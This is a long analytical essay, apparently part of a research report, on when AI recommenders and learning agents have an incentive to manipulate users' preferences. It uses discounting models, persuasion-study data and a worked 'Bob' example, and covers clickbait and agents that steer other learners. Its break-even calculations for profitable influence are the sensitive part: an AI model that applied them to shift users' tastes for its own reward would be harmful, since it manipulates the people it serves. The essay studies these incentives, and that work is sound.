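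Political opinions seem to fade much faster. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. One month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on experiments about election candidates, reports that the conversations raised support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of that increase remained a month later.

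The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, comparing AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. In September 2026 they contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the three experiments on political attitudes answered, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

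Two smaller experiments from 2026 measured other outcomes after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* measured 400 participants' willingness to accept that they might be wrong. The gain at two weeks was 1.02 times the initial gain, but the margin of error allows for a loss of about half. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), about 60 people talked to a chatbot that favoured moral duties and about 60 to one that favoured good consequences. Two weeks later, the first group's shift towards duty had partly worn off but was still above its starting level. The second group's shift did not decline significantly.

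| Study | What it measured | Delay | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | About all |
| *General Intellectual Humility* | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | About all, with a wide margin |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Political attitudes | 1 month | 36–42% |
| *AI chatbots can persuade voters* | Support for a candidate | 1 month | About a third |
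| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Political attitudes | 5–10 months | 14% |

The difference between conspiracy beliefs and political attitudes may come from what people hear afterwards. Someone who has changed their mind about a tax policy will probably hear the opposing argument again soon, but someone who has changed their mind about a particular conspiracy theory is less likely to. None of these experiments tested that explanation.

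How long a change appears to last also depends on the comparison researchers use, because shaping a preference means making it different from what it would otherwise have been. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which an AI system corrected people's misconceptions. Over two months, belief in the misconceptions rose again by 6 points in the corrected group and fell by 9.8 points in a group that had only had a neutral conversation with an AI system. The gap between the groups therefore narrowed by almost 16 points. More than half of that came from the neutral group, so following only the corrected group would have missed most of the fading.

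### From measured decay to a break-even point

We use a week as the formula's time step for convenience. The ten-month study found 14% of the effect left, and ten months is about 43.5 weeks. If the effect faded at a steady rate, ρ would be 0.14^(1/43.5), or about 0.956 per week. This calculation treats everyone as having waited ten months, although some people answered after five. Given the uncertainty in the measured effect, ρ could be anywhere from about 0.92 to 0.97. The one-month results give about 0.80 per week.

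The table below shows how these values affect the threshold. The third column uses Bob's numbers, as if his one bad step lasted a week, and the last column assumes the cost is ten times the weekly gain.

| Persistence per week (ρ) | All later gains, in weeks of the first gain | γ* for Bob | γ* if c = 10g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (permanent) | no limit | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 0.956 (ten-month study) | 23 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
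| 0.80 (one-month study) | 5 | 0.62 | none |

The measured rate of fading hardly matters for Bob, but it can determine whether a change that requires giving up more is worthwhile. At a persistence of 0.80, a system should never give up more than about five weeks' worth of gain to change an opinion, however little it discounts the future.

The two estimates differ because changes in opinion don't fade at a steady rate. If the effect lost 20% of its size every week, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but 14% remained. Much of the change seems to disappear in the first few weeks, while the rest fades slowly. If we treat the one-month and ten-month results as two points on the same curve, the later gains add up to about 18 weeks' worth. This figure is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

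All of these estimates describe a single conversation with no follow-up. A chatbot that someone uses every day could repeat its arguments whenever their effect began to fade, so the cost of the change would depend on the cost of repeating them. The experiments provide only limited evidence about this. Participants in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. In the 2026 study, people enjoyed talking to the AI systems more than to the human canvassers. If persuasion is this pleasant, c may be close to zero, and the change need not last long to be worth making. But the participants were paid volunteers, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that such long conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

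A larger gap is that these studies mostly measured beliefs and attitudes, while the investment in Bob depends on his taste for the content. The 2026 study came closest to measuring behaviour, with an experiment on charitable giving. After talking to an AI system, people gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did. The researchers found no detectable effect when they offered participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months later. None of the follow-ups measured whether people had come to rate the AI system's own output more highly, which would determine g.

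## How do different ways of weighting the future change the answer?

The break-even rule assumes exponential discounting, in which a system multiplies a reward by the same γ for every step of delay. Under this assumption, converting Bob is worthwhile at any γ above 0.55. Some other ways of weighting the future give a different answer for the same person and the same content. The calculations below change only the weights and keep Bob's figures, a loss of 110 now and a permanent gain of 90 per step.

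### Counting a fixed number of steps

With a plain sum over H steps, the system incurs the cost in the first step and collects the gain in the other H − 1, so with persistence ρ shaping is worth

−c + g(1 − ρ^(H−1)) / (1 − ρ)

For a permanent change this becomes −c + g(H − 1), which is above zero when H is more than 1 + c/g. For Bob that is 2.2, hence his threshold of three steps. When the gain fades, the condition is

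H > 1 + ln(1 − c(1 − ρ)/g) / ln ρ

If Bob's gain halved at every step, three steps would still be enough, because 90 + 45 is more than 110. At ρ = 0.2 the system would need four steps. At ρ = 0.1 the number inside the first logarithm is negative and no horizon is long enough, because the cost is above g/(1 − ρ), the same ceiling that applies to a discounting system.

If converting Bob cost 450, five times the initial gain per step, it would take at least seven steps to be worthwhile if the change were permanent, and at least eight if the gain shrank by a tenth each step.

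The answer depends largely on whether the planning horizon ends at a fixed step or moves forward with the system. In a session that always ends after ten steps, the system gains by converting Bob at any of the first eight. At the ninth, only one step of gain remains, and that gain of 90 is less than what the system loses by converting him. A system that always plans ten steps ahead always has ten steps left, so it gains by converting Bob whenever it meets him.

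### Hyperbolic weights

Experiments on animals, and later on people, suggested a different pattern. According to the research Laibson (1997) describes in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, people discount heavily between now and soon, but much less between two distant dates. The simplest weights with this property are 1/(1 + kt), where t is the number of steps of delay and k sets how steeply the weights fall at first. With k = 1, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

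With these weights, Bob's later gains total 45 + 30 + 22.5 + 18 = 115.5 by the fifth step. They first exceed 110 at that step, so converting him is worthwhile from H = 5.

Exponential weights add up to a finite total, but hyperbolic weights do not. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, though very slowly. Over an endless horizon a permanent change therefore pays whatever it costs. (The total for leaving Bob alone is infinite too, so the comparison has to be between the two running totals, and the one for converting him eventually pulls ahead for good.)

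In practice, "eventually" can be a very long time. With k = 1, a change that causes a loss of five times the per-step gain becomes worthwhile after 227 steps. If the loss is ten times the gain, it takes 33,617 steps, or 92 years at one step a day. Without discounting, it would take only 12 steps. Increasing the loss by one more multiple of the gain makes the required horizon about 2.7 times longer.

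Under hyperbolic discounting, the total value of the gain is finite again if the gain fades over time. If it shrinks by a tenth per step and k = 1, all the later gains together are worth 1.73 times the first one before discounting, or 156 points for Bob, so converting him is still worthwhile. If the gain halves at every step, they are worth only 70 points, and converting him is not worthwhile. Bob's break-even persistence, the fraction of the gain that remains after each step, is about 0.79. Under exponential discounting with γ = 0.9, a persistence of 0.5 would be more than enough.

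Whether the value of a permanent change has a ceiling also depends on the exact shape of the curve. Laibson uses a more general family in which the weight is 1/(1 + αt) raised to some power. If that power is above 1, the weights have a finite sum. With weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the later gains would never be worth more than 58 points, and converting Bob would not be worthwhile over any horizon. In the example Laibson plots, the power is only 1/20, so the weight drops to about 0.56 after one period and is still about 0.45 after a hundred.

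### Now or next step?

So far the comparison has been between converting Bob now and never converting him. A system can also wait.

Suppose it compares acting now with acting one step later, and let w be the weight of the next step. Waiting moves the cost from a weight of 1 to a weight of w, which saves c(1 − w). It also forgoes the gain that would have arrived at the next step, which counts for gw. After that, the two plans bring in the same rewards. For a permanent change, acting now is therefore better than waiting a step when

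w > c / (c + g)

For Bob the right-hand side is 0.55, the break-even discount factor. With exponential discounting w is γ, so if the conversion is worth doing, it is worth doing at once. With other weights, a conversion can be worth doing but better delayed. At k = 1 the next step has a weight of 0.5. Waiting saves 55 points and forgoes 45, so the system scores higher by converting Bob at the next step than by converting him today. Even at H = 5, converting him now is worth 5.5 points and converting him a step later is worth 15.5.

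At the next step, the weights start again from 1, so the system makes the same comparison and gets the same result. If it makes a new plan at every step, it will always plan to convert Bob soon and never do it.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz imagined someone who plans their consumption over the coming years and reconsiders the plan as time passes, with no surprises along the way. He proved that this person will generally stick to the plan only if they discount at a constant rate. At a constant rate, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so they have no reason to change the plan. Strotz called the tendency to put off unpleasant tasks the "mañana effect".

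Strotz also distinguished weights that depend on a reward's date from weights that depend on its distance from the present. Only the second kind leads a planner to abandon earlier plans. Suppose a developer trains an AI policy on a whole conversation, with weights counted from the first message, and then freezes it. The weights are attached to fixed positions in the conversation, so the policy carries out whichever plan had the highest total. With the weights above, it would convert Bob at the second step. A system that made a new plan at every message, counting from the present each time, would always put off converting him.

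### Present bias

A simpler model of the same tendency keeps the constant γ and multiplies all future weights by an extra factor b, so the weights are 1, bγ, bγ², bγ³ and so on. Laibson borrowed this form from earlier work on how generations care about their descendants and used it to model the conflict between a person's present and future selves.

If a system with these weights converts Bob now, the result is worth −c + bγg/(1 − γ), so acting now beats never acting when

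c < bγg / (1 − γ)

Since the next step has a weight of bγ, acting now beats acting a step later when bγ > c/(c + g), which is the same as

c < bγg / (1 − bγ)

With b = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the first limit is 405 and the second is about 74, so Bob's cost of 110 lies between them. To the system, converting him now is worth 295 points, while converting him one step later is worth 315 as judged now, so it postpones. The comparison is the same at every later step, so the system never converts him, although the conversion is worth 700 points under plain exponential discounting at γ = 0.9.

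A stronger version of the mistake appears at higher costs. If converting Bob cost 500, acting now would be worse than never acting. But a plan to convert him at the next step would look attractive, because b would then shrink the cost as well as the gains. Such plans look good at any cost up to 810, the limit for an unbiased system with the same γ.

Long-run patience does little to prevent postponement. Whether the system acts at once depends on bγ, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 only lowers the b it needs from 0.61 to 0.56. Laibson uses b = 0.6 and γ = 0.99 in a figure. With those values the system would act at once in Bob's case, but only narrowly, since bγ is 0.594 and the threshold is 0.55. Postponement is more likely if the gain fades over time, because waiting then delays most of the gain without losing it. If Bob's gain shrank by a tenth per step, the limits of 405 and 74 would fall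 to 213 and 39.

### Systems that know they will postpone

The endless delay depends on the system wrongly expecting its future self to act. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares "naive" people, who don't foresee their own bias, with "sophisticated" people, who do.

In one of their examples, a person must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, b is 0.5 and there is no other discounting. Someone without the bias writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst film. The naive person puts the report off, because missing a film worth 3 today seems worse than missing one worth 5 next week, which counts for only 2.5. The naive person delays for the same reason on the next two Saturdays, and so misses the best film.

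The sophisticated person works backwards. They know that on the third Saturday they would put the report off until the fourth, since 8 is more than half of 13. On the second Saturday, they would therefore be choosing between losing 5 at once and losing 13 later, which they count as 6.5, so they would write the report that day. Knowing this, they see the film on the first Saturday and write the report one week late.

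The deadline eventually forces the naive person to act. Bob's case has no deadline, so nothing stops the delay. A system that foresaw its own behaviour would act much sooner. If it expected to convert Bob at the next step, it would wait, because waiting would be worth 315 and converting him now would be worth 295. If it expected to wait again at the next step and convert him at the one after, waiting would be worth only 283.5, so it would convert him now. If its behaviour follows a predictable pattern, it therefore delays by one step at most. Making such a system better at predicting itself would lead it to influence Bob, where a more naive one would leave him alone.

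Having more options can make a naive system's delays worse. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, found that a person may pass up a good option because they plan to take a better one, and then never take it. Suppose our system could also give Bob a harmless taste for cookery videos, losing 20 points up front to gain 30 per step, but could make only one of the two changes. If the cookery option were the only one, the system would take it at once, and it would be worth 115 points. But converting Bob at the next step looks worth 315, so the system passes up the cookery videos and then postpones the conversion as well.

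So far, the losses from influence have come before the gains. O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 paper also covers the reverse case, in which the pleasure comes first and present bias leads people to act too soon. Suppose that a sensational post earned 50 points at once and lost 10 points at every later step because the user trusted the feed less. At γ = 0.9, the later losses total 90 after discounting, so an unbiased system wouldn't show the post. With b = 0.5, they count for only 45, so the system would show it. Present bias is therefore not a general protection against influence, because it discourages slow investments in people's tastes but encourages quick exploitation.

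### When the weights reflect uncertainty

Designers rarely give a system present-biased or hyperbolic weights on purpose, but such weights can arise when a system is unsure how long it has.

A fixed chance of losing a user at each step acts as an extra discount factor. But as Said (2018) points out in *Hyperbolic discounting*, people usually don't know the hazard rate, the risk per unit of time that a future reward disappears. In 1998 Peter Sozou proposed that averaging over the possible rates produces hyperbolic discounting.

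If the hazard rate is h, the chance that the reward survives for a time t is e^(−ht). Suppose h follows an exponential distribution with mean k, so smaller values are more likely. Averaging e^(−ht) over this distribution gives exactly 1/(1 + kt). *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes the same result for an animal that stores food without knowing how often others raid the store.

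For Bob, the hazard is that he stops using the service. With k = 1, the system estimates a one in two chance that he stays for the next step. If he does, its estimate for the following step rises to two in three, and then to three in four if he stays again, because each step he stays is evidence that he is the kind of user who tends to stay.

At the first step, the system does best to wait because waiting has an even chance of saving the 110 points it would have spent on a user who leaves immediately, and an even chance of losing one step's gain of 90. On average, waiting is worth 10 points. If Bob is still there at the next step, the weight on the step after that is two thirds, which is above 0.55, so the system converts him.

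So the same curve makes one system postpone acting forever and another delay by only one step. The first always starts again at k = 1. The second learns from Bob's continued presence and lowers its k from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.33, and its later choices agree with its first plan. A developer who knows only that a system's weights look hyperbolic therefore can't tell whether it will carry out a plan to influence someone.

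Sozou's account doesn't explain every kind of impatience. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* assumes that the perceived chance of getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay and that the reward's value is its expected value. This leaves out any dislike of waiting itself, so a person or system with such a dislike could still be inconsistent in the way Strotz described.

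Averaging over discount factors has a similar effect to averaging over hazard rates. Suppose a system valued each plan by averaging two estimates, one made at γ = 0.1 and one at γ = 0.95. It would value converting Bob at 750 points. But the next step would have a weight of 0.525, just under 0.55, so a system that replanned at every step would postpone the conversion forever.

### Judging by the long-run average

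The average-reward criterion uses no weights. It ranks policies by their average reward per step over an endless run, so a reward that occurs only once has no effect on the ranking.

If the system converts Bob, its average is 99.8 points per step after 1,000 steps and approaches 100 in the long run. If it leaves him alone, the average is 10. If the first piece of content had instead lost the system a million points, the average would be about −900 after 1,000 steps and 99 after a million, but the limit would still be 100. Under this criterion, any permanent gain outweighs any one-off loss.

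A one-off change that fades adds nothing to the average over an endless run. If Bob's gain halved at every step, converting him once would bring in 180 points and use up 110. The net gain of 70 points averages to zero per step, so the criterion ranks converting him level with leaving him alone. It would do the same if the conversion lost 70 points.

Recurring costs do count, so shaping wins only if upkeep per step is below the steady yield of 90. A system can also let a change fade and then repeat it. Suppose each repeat costs the full 110 points and restores the full gain, which then halves at every step. The best schedule repeats the change every four steps and earns an average of about 11.9 points per step more than leaving Bob alone. Some schedule of this kind is profitable whenever the cost c is less than g/(1 − ρ), the same ceiling that applies to a very patient discounting system.

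Leaving one-off losses out of the average also assumes that the system deals with the same person forever. A platform whose users come and go must convert each newcomer separately, so the loss recurs and counts towards the average. With Bob's numbers, conversion is worthwhile if users stay for more than 2.2 steps on average, the same threshold as for a finite sum.

Carroll and colleagues use the long-run average to prove a general result about real-time reward. It covers cases with two preference states where the system can move the person from one to the other, the person can't go back, and nothing happens by chance. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough. Bob doesn't quite meet these conditions because he returns to his natural state when the content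 stops, but the conclusion still holds for him.

### Learning to influence other learners

Designers sometimes choose average reward because they want a system that influences others. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer et al., 2022) studies programs that learn while interacting with other learning programs. Each program's actions affect what the others learn, much as a recommender's choices affect a user's tastes. Earlier methods took this into account but looked only a few learning updates ahead or discounted later reward. The paper's method, FURTHER, trains agents on average reward so that they influence how the other learners end up behaving.

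Their clearest experiment resembles Bob's case. Two players repeatedly choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, these rewards are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. The second player was a simple learning program that estimated what each choice earns and started out favouring Stravinsky.

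The first player can accept Stravinsky and earn 1 per round. The FURTHER agent instead kept choosing Bach and earned nothing until the other program's estimate for Stravinsky dropped below its estimate for Bach. It then earned 2 per round. It did this consistently, while LILI, a discounting method that also models the other player's learning, often settled for Stravinsky.

In our terms, c is 1 per round for as long as the other player holds out, and g is also 1. The formula for influence that takes n steps gives a break-even discount factor of 0.5^(1/n), which is about 0.93 for ten rounds and 0.993 for a hundred. A perfect planner with a high enough γ should therefore also hold out. But Kim and colleagues found that LILI, which discounts, did worse than FURTHER at every discount factor they tried, and that its learning became unstable as γ approached 1. LILI probably failed to influence the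 other player as much because it was hard to train as because of its objective. A better training method could solve the training problem without changing γ.

The researchers repeated the comparison in other games, with 20 runs of each. When two copies of the same method played a cooperative game with a good and a mediocre stable outcome, FURTHER consistently reached the good one, while the others sometimes got stuck in the mediocre one. In simulated sumo matches between two four-legged robots, FURTHER won 60.6% of the time against LILI and 63.9% against a method that ignores the opponent's learning. It also did better than LILI in a battle between two teams of 25.

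None of these experiments involved people, and the method's main assumption may not hold for them. It assumes that the other learners never get permanently stuck, so the long-run average reward doesn't depend on where they started. Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the other learner had stopped trying new things, the average reward their agent could reach depended on that learner's initial estimates, and with some estimates the agent could get no more than the reward for mutual betrayal. The initial estimates made no difference when the learner kept exploring. A person with firm convictions may be more like the learner that had stopped exploring.

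Influence of this kind can benefit both sides. Kim, Riemer and colleagues worked through some small games by hand in a follow-up paper, *Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria* (2022). In the concert game, players who take each other's learning into account can settle into alternating between Bach and Stravinsky, which earns each of them 1.5 per round. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, they can keep cooperating by responding to betrayal with betrayal.

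### Being patient enough

Average reward can't distinguish between policies that differ only for a limited time. Converting Bob now and converting him in a thousand steps give the same average, although the delay loses 90 points at every step. Kim and colleagues had the same problem, since their objective doesn't depend on how long the other learners take to change. In practice they also trained their agents on how far rewards along the way differ from the long-run average, which favours reaching that average with smaller losses.

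Blackwell optimality handles such cases more systematically. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every γ above some threshold below 1, so making the system more patient beyond that threshold doesn't change what it should do. Such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions.

For Bob, the Blackwell-optimal policy is to convert him, and it is optimal at any discount factor above 0.55. If his gain halved at every step and the system could convert him only once, the undiscounted gains would total 180, so converting him would still be Blackwell optimal as long as the loss from doing so was below 180. Under average reward, converting him and leaving him alone would be equally good. Under Blackwell optimality, converting him now is also better than converting him later.

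The definition doesn't specify how close to 1 γ must be, and the answer depends on the person. If permanently changing someone sacrifices 100 times what it then gains per step, the change is worthwhile to the system only when γ is above about 0.990. For someone whose change sacrifices 1,000 times the gain per step, the threshold is about 0.999. A developer who sets γ to 0.99 to approximate "very patient" will therefore get a system that leaves the second person alone, while a truly patient system would change them.

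The table below applies each criterion to Bob. The last two columns show the highest cost at which acting now beats never acting if the gain is 90 per step.

| Criterion | Does converting Bob pay at a cost of 110? | Cost limit, permanent change | Cost limit, gain fading by a tenth per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Yes, as at any γ above 0.55 | 810 | 426 |
| Finite sum, H = 10 | Yes, as at any H from 3 | 810 | 551 |
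| Hyperbolic, k = 1, endless horizon | Yes (from H = 5), but waiting a step looks better | None | 156 |
| Present bias, b = 0.5, γ = 0.9 | Yes, but a system unaware of its bias always postpones it | 405 (74 to beat waiting a step) | 213 (39 to beat waiting a step) |
| Average reward | Yes | None | A one-off change counts for nothing; 900 if the system can repeat it |
| Blackwell optimality | Yes | None | 900 |

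## Does a longer horizon always strengthen the incentive to influence?

Converting Bob loses points over one or two steps, gains them over three, and stays worthwhile at every longer horizon. If all influence worked this way, a developer could prevent it by keeping the horizon short. Krueger and colleagues argued roughly this in 2020, reasoning that a shift in a system's users can improve only its future performance, so a myopic system has no incentive to cause one. In 2023, Carroll, Chan and colleagues gave the example of a recommender, which can't make someone addicted in a single step but could try to if it were capable and optimised over many steps.

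Other researchers found such incentives in systems that make only one decision. *Agent Incentives* (2021), which uses the same kind of causal diagram as Carey and colleagues, gives an example of a recommender that chooses once and still has an incentive to influence the user's opinions. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) drew a similar diagram for "delicate state", a part of the world that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. YouTube had a further reason to distrust short horizons, because they reward clickbait.

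In the 2024 paper that introduced Bob, Carroll and colleagues argue that each side is right about some kinds of influence.

### What changes as the horizon grows

A longer horizon can make influence possible. If it takes 20 steps to teach someone a difficult idea or wear down an objection, a system trained over ten steps never reaches the result and can't learn to pursue it. (It can still change people by accident. A system that counts only the current step may act on the same person thousands of times, and small changes that each earn something at once can add up.)

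A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile when it was already possible, as with Bob. In the paper's main text, converting him is optimal only when the horizon is longer than two steps, but one table lists it as optimal at every horizon. The main text is right, because at two steps the total is 0 for converting him and 20 for leaving him alone.

Finally, a longer horizon can weaken the incentive to influence when the harm arrives late. Influence that looks good over one step may look bad over ten, because only the longer sum includes that harm.

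A single kind of influence can show any combination of these effects. Carroll and colleagues expect many kinds to become possible, and then optimal, as H grows.

### Why a lasting gain wins in the end

Theorem 1, mentioned in the previous section, gives conditions under which influence must become optimal. It covers a person with two preference states, θ₀ at the start and θ′ after influence, who can't return from θ′ to θ₀. The number of outside states is finite, and nothing happens by chance. Only one action, taken in one particular state that the system can reach, moves the person from θ₀ to θ′.

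Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average of real-time reward per step when the system follows policy π from outside state s and preference state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the state just after the influencing action. The theorem requires a policy π and some ε above zero for which

r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never influence the person. If the condition holds, then every optimal policy influences the person once H is large enough.

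The proof uses a policy that takes the shortest route to the state where influence is possible, influences the person there, and then follows π. The rewards along that route are a one-off sum that doesn't affect the long-run average, so the new policy has the same average as π. Its long-run average reward per step therefore exceeds that of any non-influencing policy by more than ε, and its total reward over h steps is more than εh higher once h is large enough. The threshold for h depends on the non-influencing policy, but there are finitely many such policies, so the proof can use the largest threshold.

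That last step needs a small addition, because an optimal policy can also depend on how many steps are left, and the number of such policies grows with the horizon. The conclusion still holds. In a deterministic world with finitely many states, any long run without influence consists of loops plus fewer leftover steps than there are states. No loop can have a higher average reward than the best non-influencing policy, so planning around the deadline adds only a bounded amount of reward, however long the horizon.

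The theorem doesn't give the required size of H, which can be very large. If converting Bob still lost 110 points but gained only 0.01 per step, it would first be worthwhile at 11,002 steps, or about 30 years at one step a day.

It also doesn't cover changes that can reverse, as Bob's can, or that happen by chance. The condition doesn't hold if the gain from a single change fades.

If a user has a fixed probability of leaving for good at each step, every policy has a long-run average of zero, so no policy can satisfy the condition. Influence might still be worthwhile, but a longer horizon no longer guarantees it. With a 50% chance of leaving at each step, converting Bob loses points over any horizon, because the 0.5 chance that he stays acts as a discount factor and is below his break-even value of 0.55.

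### Influence that pays only for a while

Carroll and colleagues also constructed an example in which influence becomes worthwhile and then stops being worthwhile. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence loses 10 in each of the first two steps, after which the person's preference state has changed. It then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero.

| Horizon (H) | Total from influence | Total from doing nothing |
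|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 11 | 25 | 11 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

A longer horizon H does not always strengthen the incentive to influence. Influence is impossible at H = 1, possible from H = 2, and optimal only from H = 6 to H = 15. For any H above 2, the total with influence is −½H² + 11½H − 41, which exceeds the total without it, H, only when H is between about 5.2 and 15.8.

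The upper limit depends on the example's rule that the system must stick with its first choice. If it could instead stop after the eleventh step, it would be 14 points ahead at that point. The influenced person rates doing nothing at −10, so the system would lose 11 points by stopping, compared with never having started. If the person then returned to normal, the system would stay 3 points ahead forever, and influence would be worthwhile at every horizon of 6 or more. Long-run losses therefore deter a far-sighted system only if it can't stop before they occur and keep enough of its earlier gains to come out ahead.

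A discount factor doesn't reproduce this pattern. Compared with doing nothing, the original plan earns −11, −11, 8, 7, 6 and so on, falling by 1 each step indefinitely. At γ = 0.8, which is about the best value for the plan, the two early losses total 19.8 and the later rewards add up to 12.8, so the plan is 7 points worse than doing nothing. A lower γ shrinks the gains, and a higher γ gives more weight to the growing losses that follow them, so no γ makes influence worthwhile. The rough conversion of γ into a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) works for steady gains like Bob's, but here it gives horizons of 5 to 16 steps for values of γ at which the system should do nothing.

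In the researchers' most contrived example, influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one. Influence earns 1 at every step, while doing nothing earns a tiny amount at the first step and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. After three steps, influence has earned 3 and doing nothing slightly more than 2, but after four, influence has earned 4 and doing nothing slightly more than 4. The theorem doesn't apply because both options have a long-run average of 1.

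### Clickbait

With clickbait, the gain comes first and the loss later, the reverse of Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues model a user who at first rates clickbait higher than ordinary news, but becomes disillusioned after seeing it and rates later recommendations lower.

Suppose that a trusting reader rates news at 10 and clickbait at 15. A reader disillusioned by clickbait rates news at 2 and clickbait at 0, and regains trust after one step of news. With a horizon of H = 1, the system should show clickbait. At H = 2, it should begin with news, because news followed by clickbait earns 25, while clickbait followed by news earns 17. If the system considered only the current rating at every step, it would alternate between clickbait and news and average 8.5 per step, whereas always showing news would average 10.

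Keinan and Ben-Porat model users who can leave, and prove that for any factor, there are cases where the best policy earns at least that many times as much as the myopic one. This gives developers a commercial reason to lengthen the horizon, whatever the effect on influence.

In a 2019 talk about YouTube's recommender, M. Chen described an attempt to reduce clickbait by using longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues count it as a success, but warn that a longer horizon could also lead the recommender to a slower strategy, such as building an addictive habit, that a short horizon had ruled out.

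Earlier examples show that this can leave few horizons, or none, without an incentive to influence. The sensational post in the previous section earned 50 points at once and lost 10 at every later step, so without discounting it is worthwhile at horizons of up to five steps. Converting Bob is worthwhile from three steps. A system that could do either would therefore have an incentive to influence at every horizon. If the post were replaced by the milder clickbait above, which is worthwhile only at H = 1, neither incentive would exist at a horizon of two steps. But a developer could find that gap only by knowing every kind of influence available and the horizons at which each is worthwhile.

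### Episode length and planning depth

So far H has mostly meant the length of an episode, after which nothing counts. It can also mean planning depth, which is how many steps ahead a system looks each time it acts in an ongoing interaction. The same H can produce different behaviour under the two meanings.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that can stay where it is and earn 1 per step, or leave for a larger one-off reward and earn nothing afterwards. In an episode of H steps, the best policy is to stay until the last step and then leave. A system that looks H steps ahead and replans at every step also plans to leave at the last step, but that step moves one step later each time it replans. It therefore stays forever if H is more than 1, and leaves at once if H is 1.

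The system's treatment of the clickbait reader differs in the same way. With a planning depth of two or more, the system always shows news. In a ten-post session, it shows nine news posts and then clickbait, because the damage to trust comes after the session ends. If the reader is still disillusioned when the next session begins, that session earns 2 + 80 + 15 = 97, while ten news posts would have earned 100. The system continues to lose 3 points per session because each session looks optimal on its own.

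An end point has the opposite effect in Bob's case, because it protects him in the last two steps of a session. If developers report a horizon without saying which kind they mean, readers can't tell whether it gives this protection.

### When one decision is more than one step

Part of the disagreement over myopia comes from what people count as a step. In *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), the recommender chooses content once, but its reward is the number of clicks over some time window. Some of those clicks come after the content has changed the user's opinions, so in the terms used here the system's horizon is longer than 1. This example is consistent with the claim of Krueger and colleagues, who were writing about systems that count only the present step's reward. Clickbait and flattery are counterexamples to that claim, because they earn their reward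 immediately.

A developer can lengthen a system's horizon unintentionally. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommenders that greedily choose the item with the highest predicted score, where the score is a long-term measure such as total viewing time for the session. YouTube's recommender worked this way in 2016. If the developer repeatedly deploys such a system, records what happens and retrains the predictor, each round matches a round of policy iteration, a standard method for finding the best long-run policy. If the predictions are accurate, the system eventually behaves as if it had planned over the whole session.

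This can happen quickly in Bob's case. Suppose that in a ten-step session the system at first leaves Bob alone, apart from occasional random tests that give the predictor something to learn from. If it shows natural Bob the content once and then goes back to doing nothing, he gives −100 twice and 10 eight times, a total of −120. Leaving him alone earns 100, so after the first retraining the system still doesn't convert him. But it has learned that continuing to show a converted Bob the content earns 80 over the next ten steps, while stopping earns −10, so it now keeps showing the content to anyone already converted.

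This changes the predicted value of showing natural Bob the content to 800, the sum of −100 once and 100 nine times. After the second retraining, the system converts him, although it has only ever picked the highest-scoring item. In practice, prediction errors, changing users and platforms' extra filtering would all interfere, and Carroll and colleagues note that nobody has measured by how much.

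A learner that counts only the current reward can also end up acting as if it were patient. Krueger and colleagues, whose agents learned to cooperate when an outer training process selected among them, also saw cooperation without such a process. They used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, with γ = 0 and a random action one time in ten. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, although defecting always earned half a point more in the current step.

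This happened because the agent's past actions affected its estimates. While it mostly cooperates, it usually earns 0. If it switches to defecting, it earns half a point once and then loses half a point at each step, because each defection now follows another. The estimate for defecting soon drops below the one for cooperating, and the agent switches back. The test shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it had only two actions and one simple delayed effect, so it isn't evidence that real recommenders do the same.

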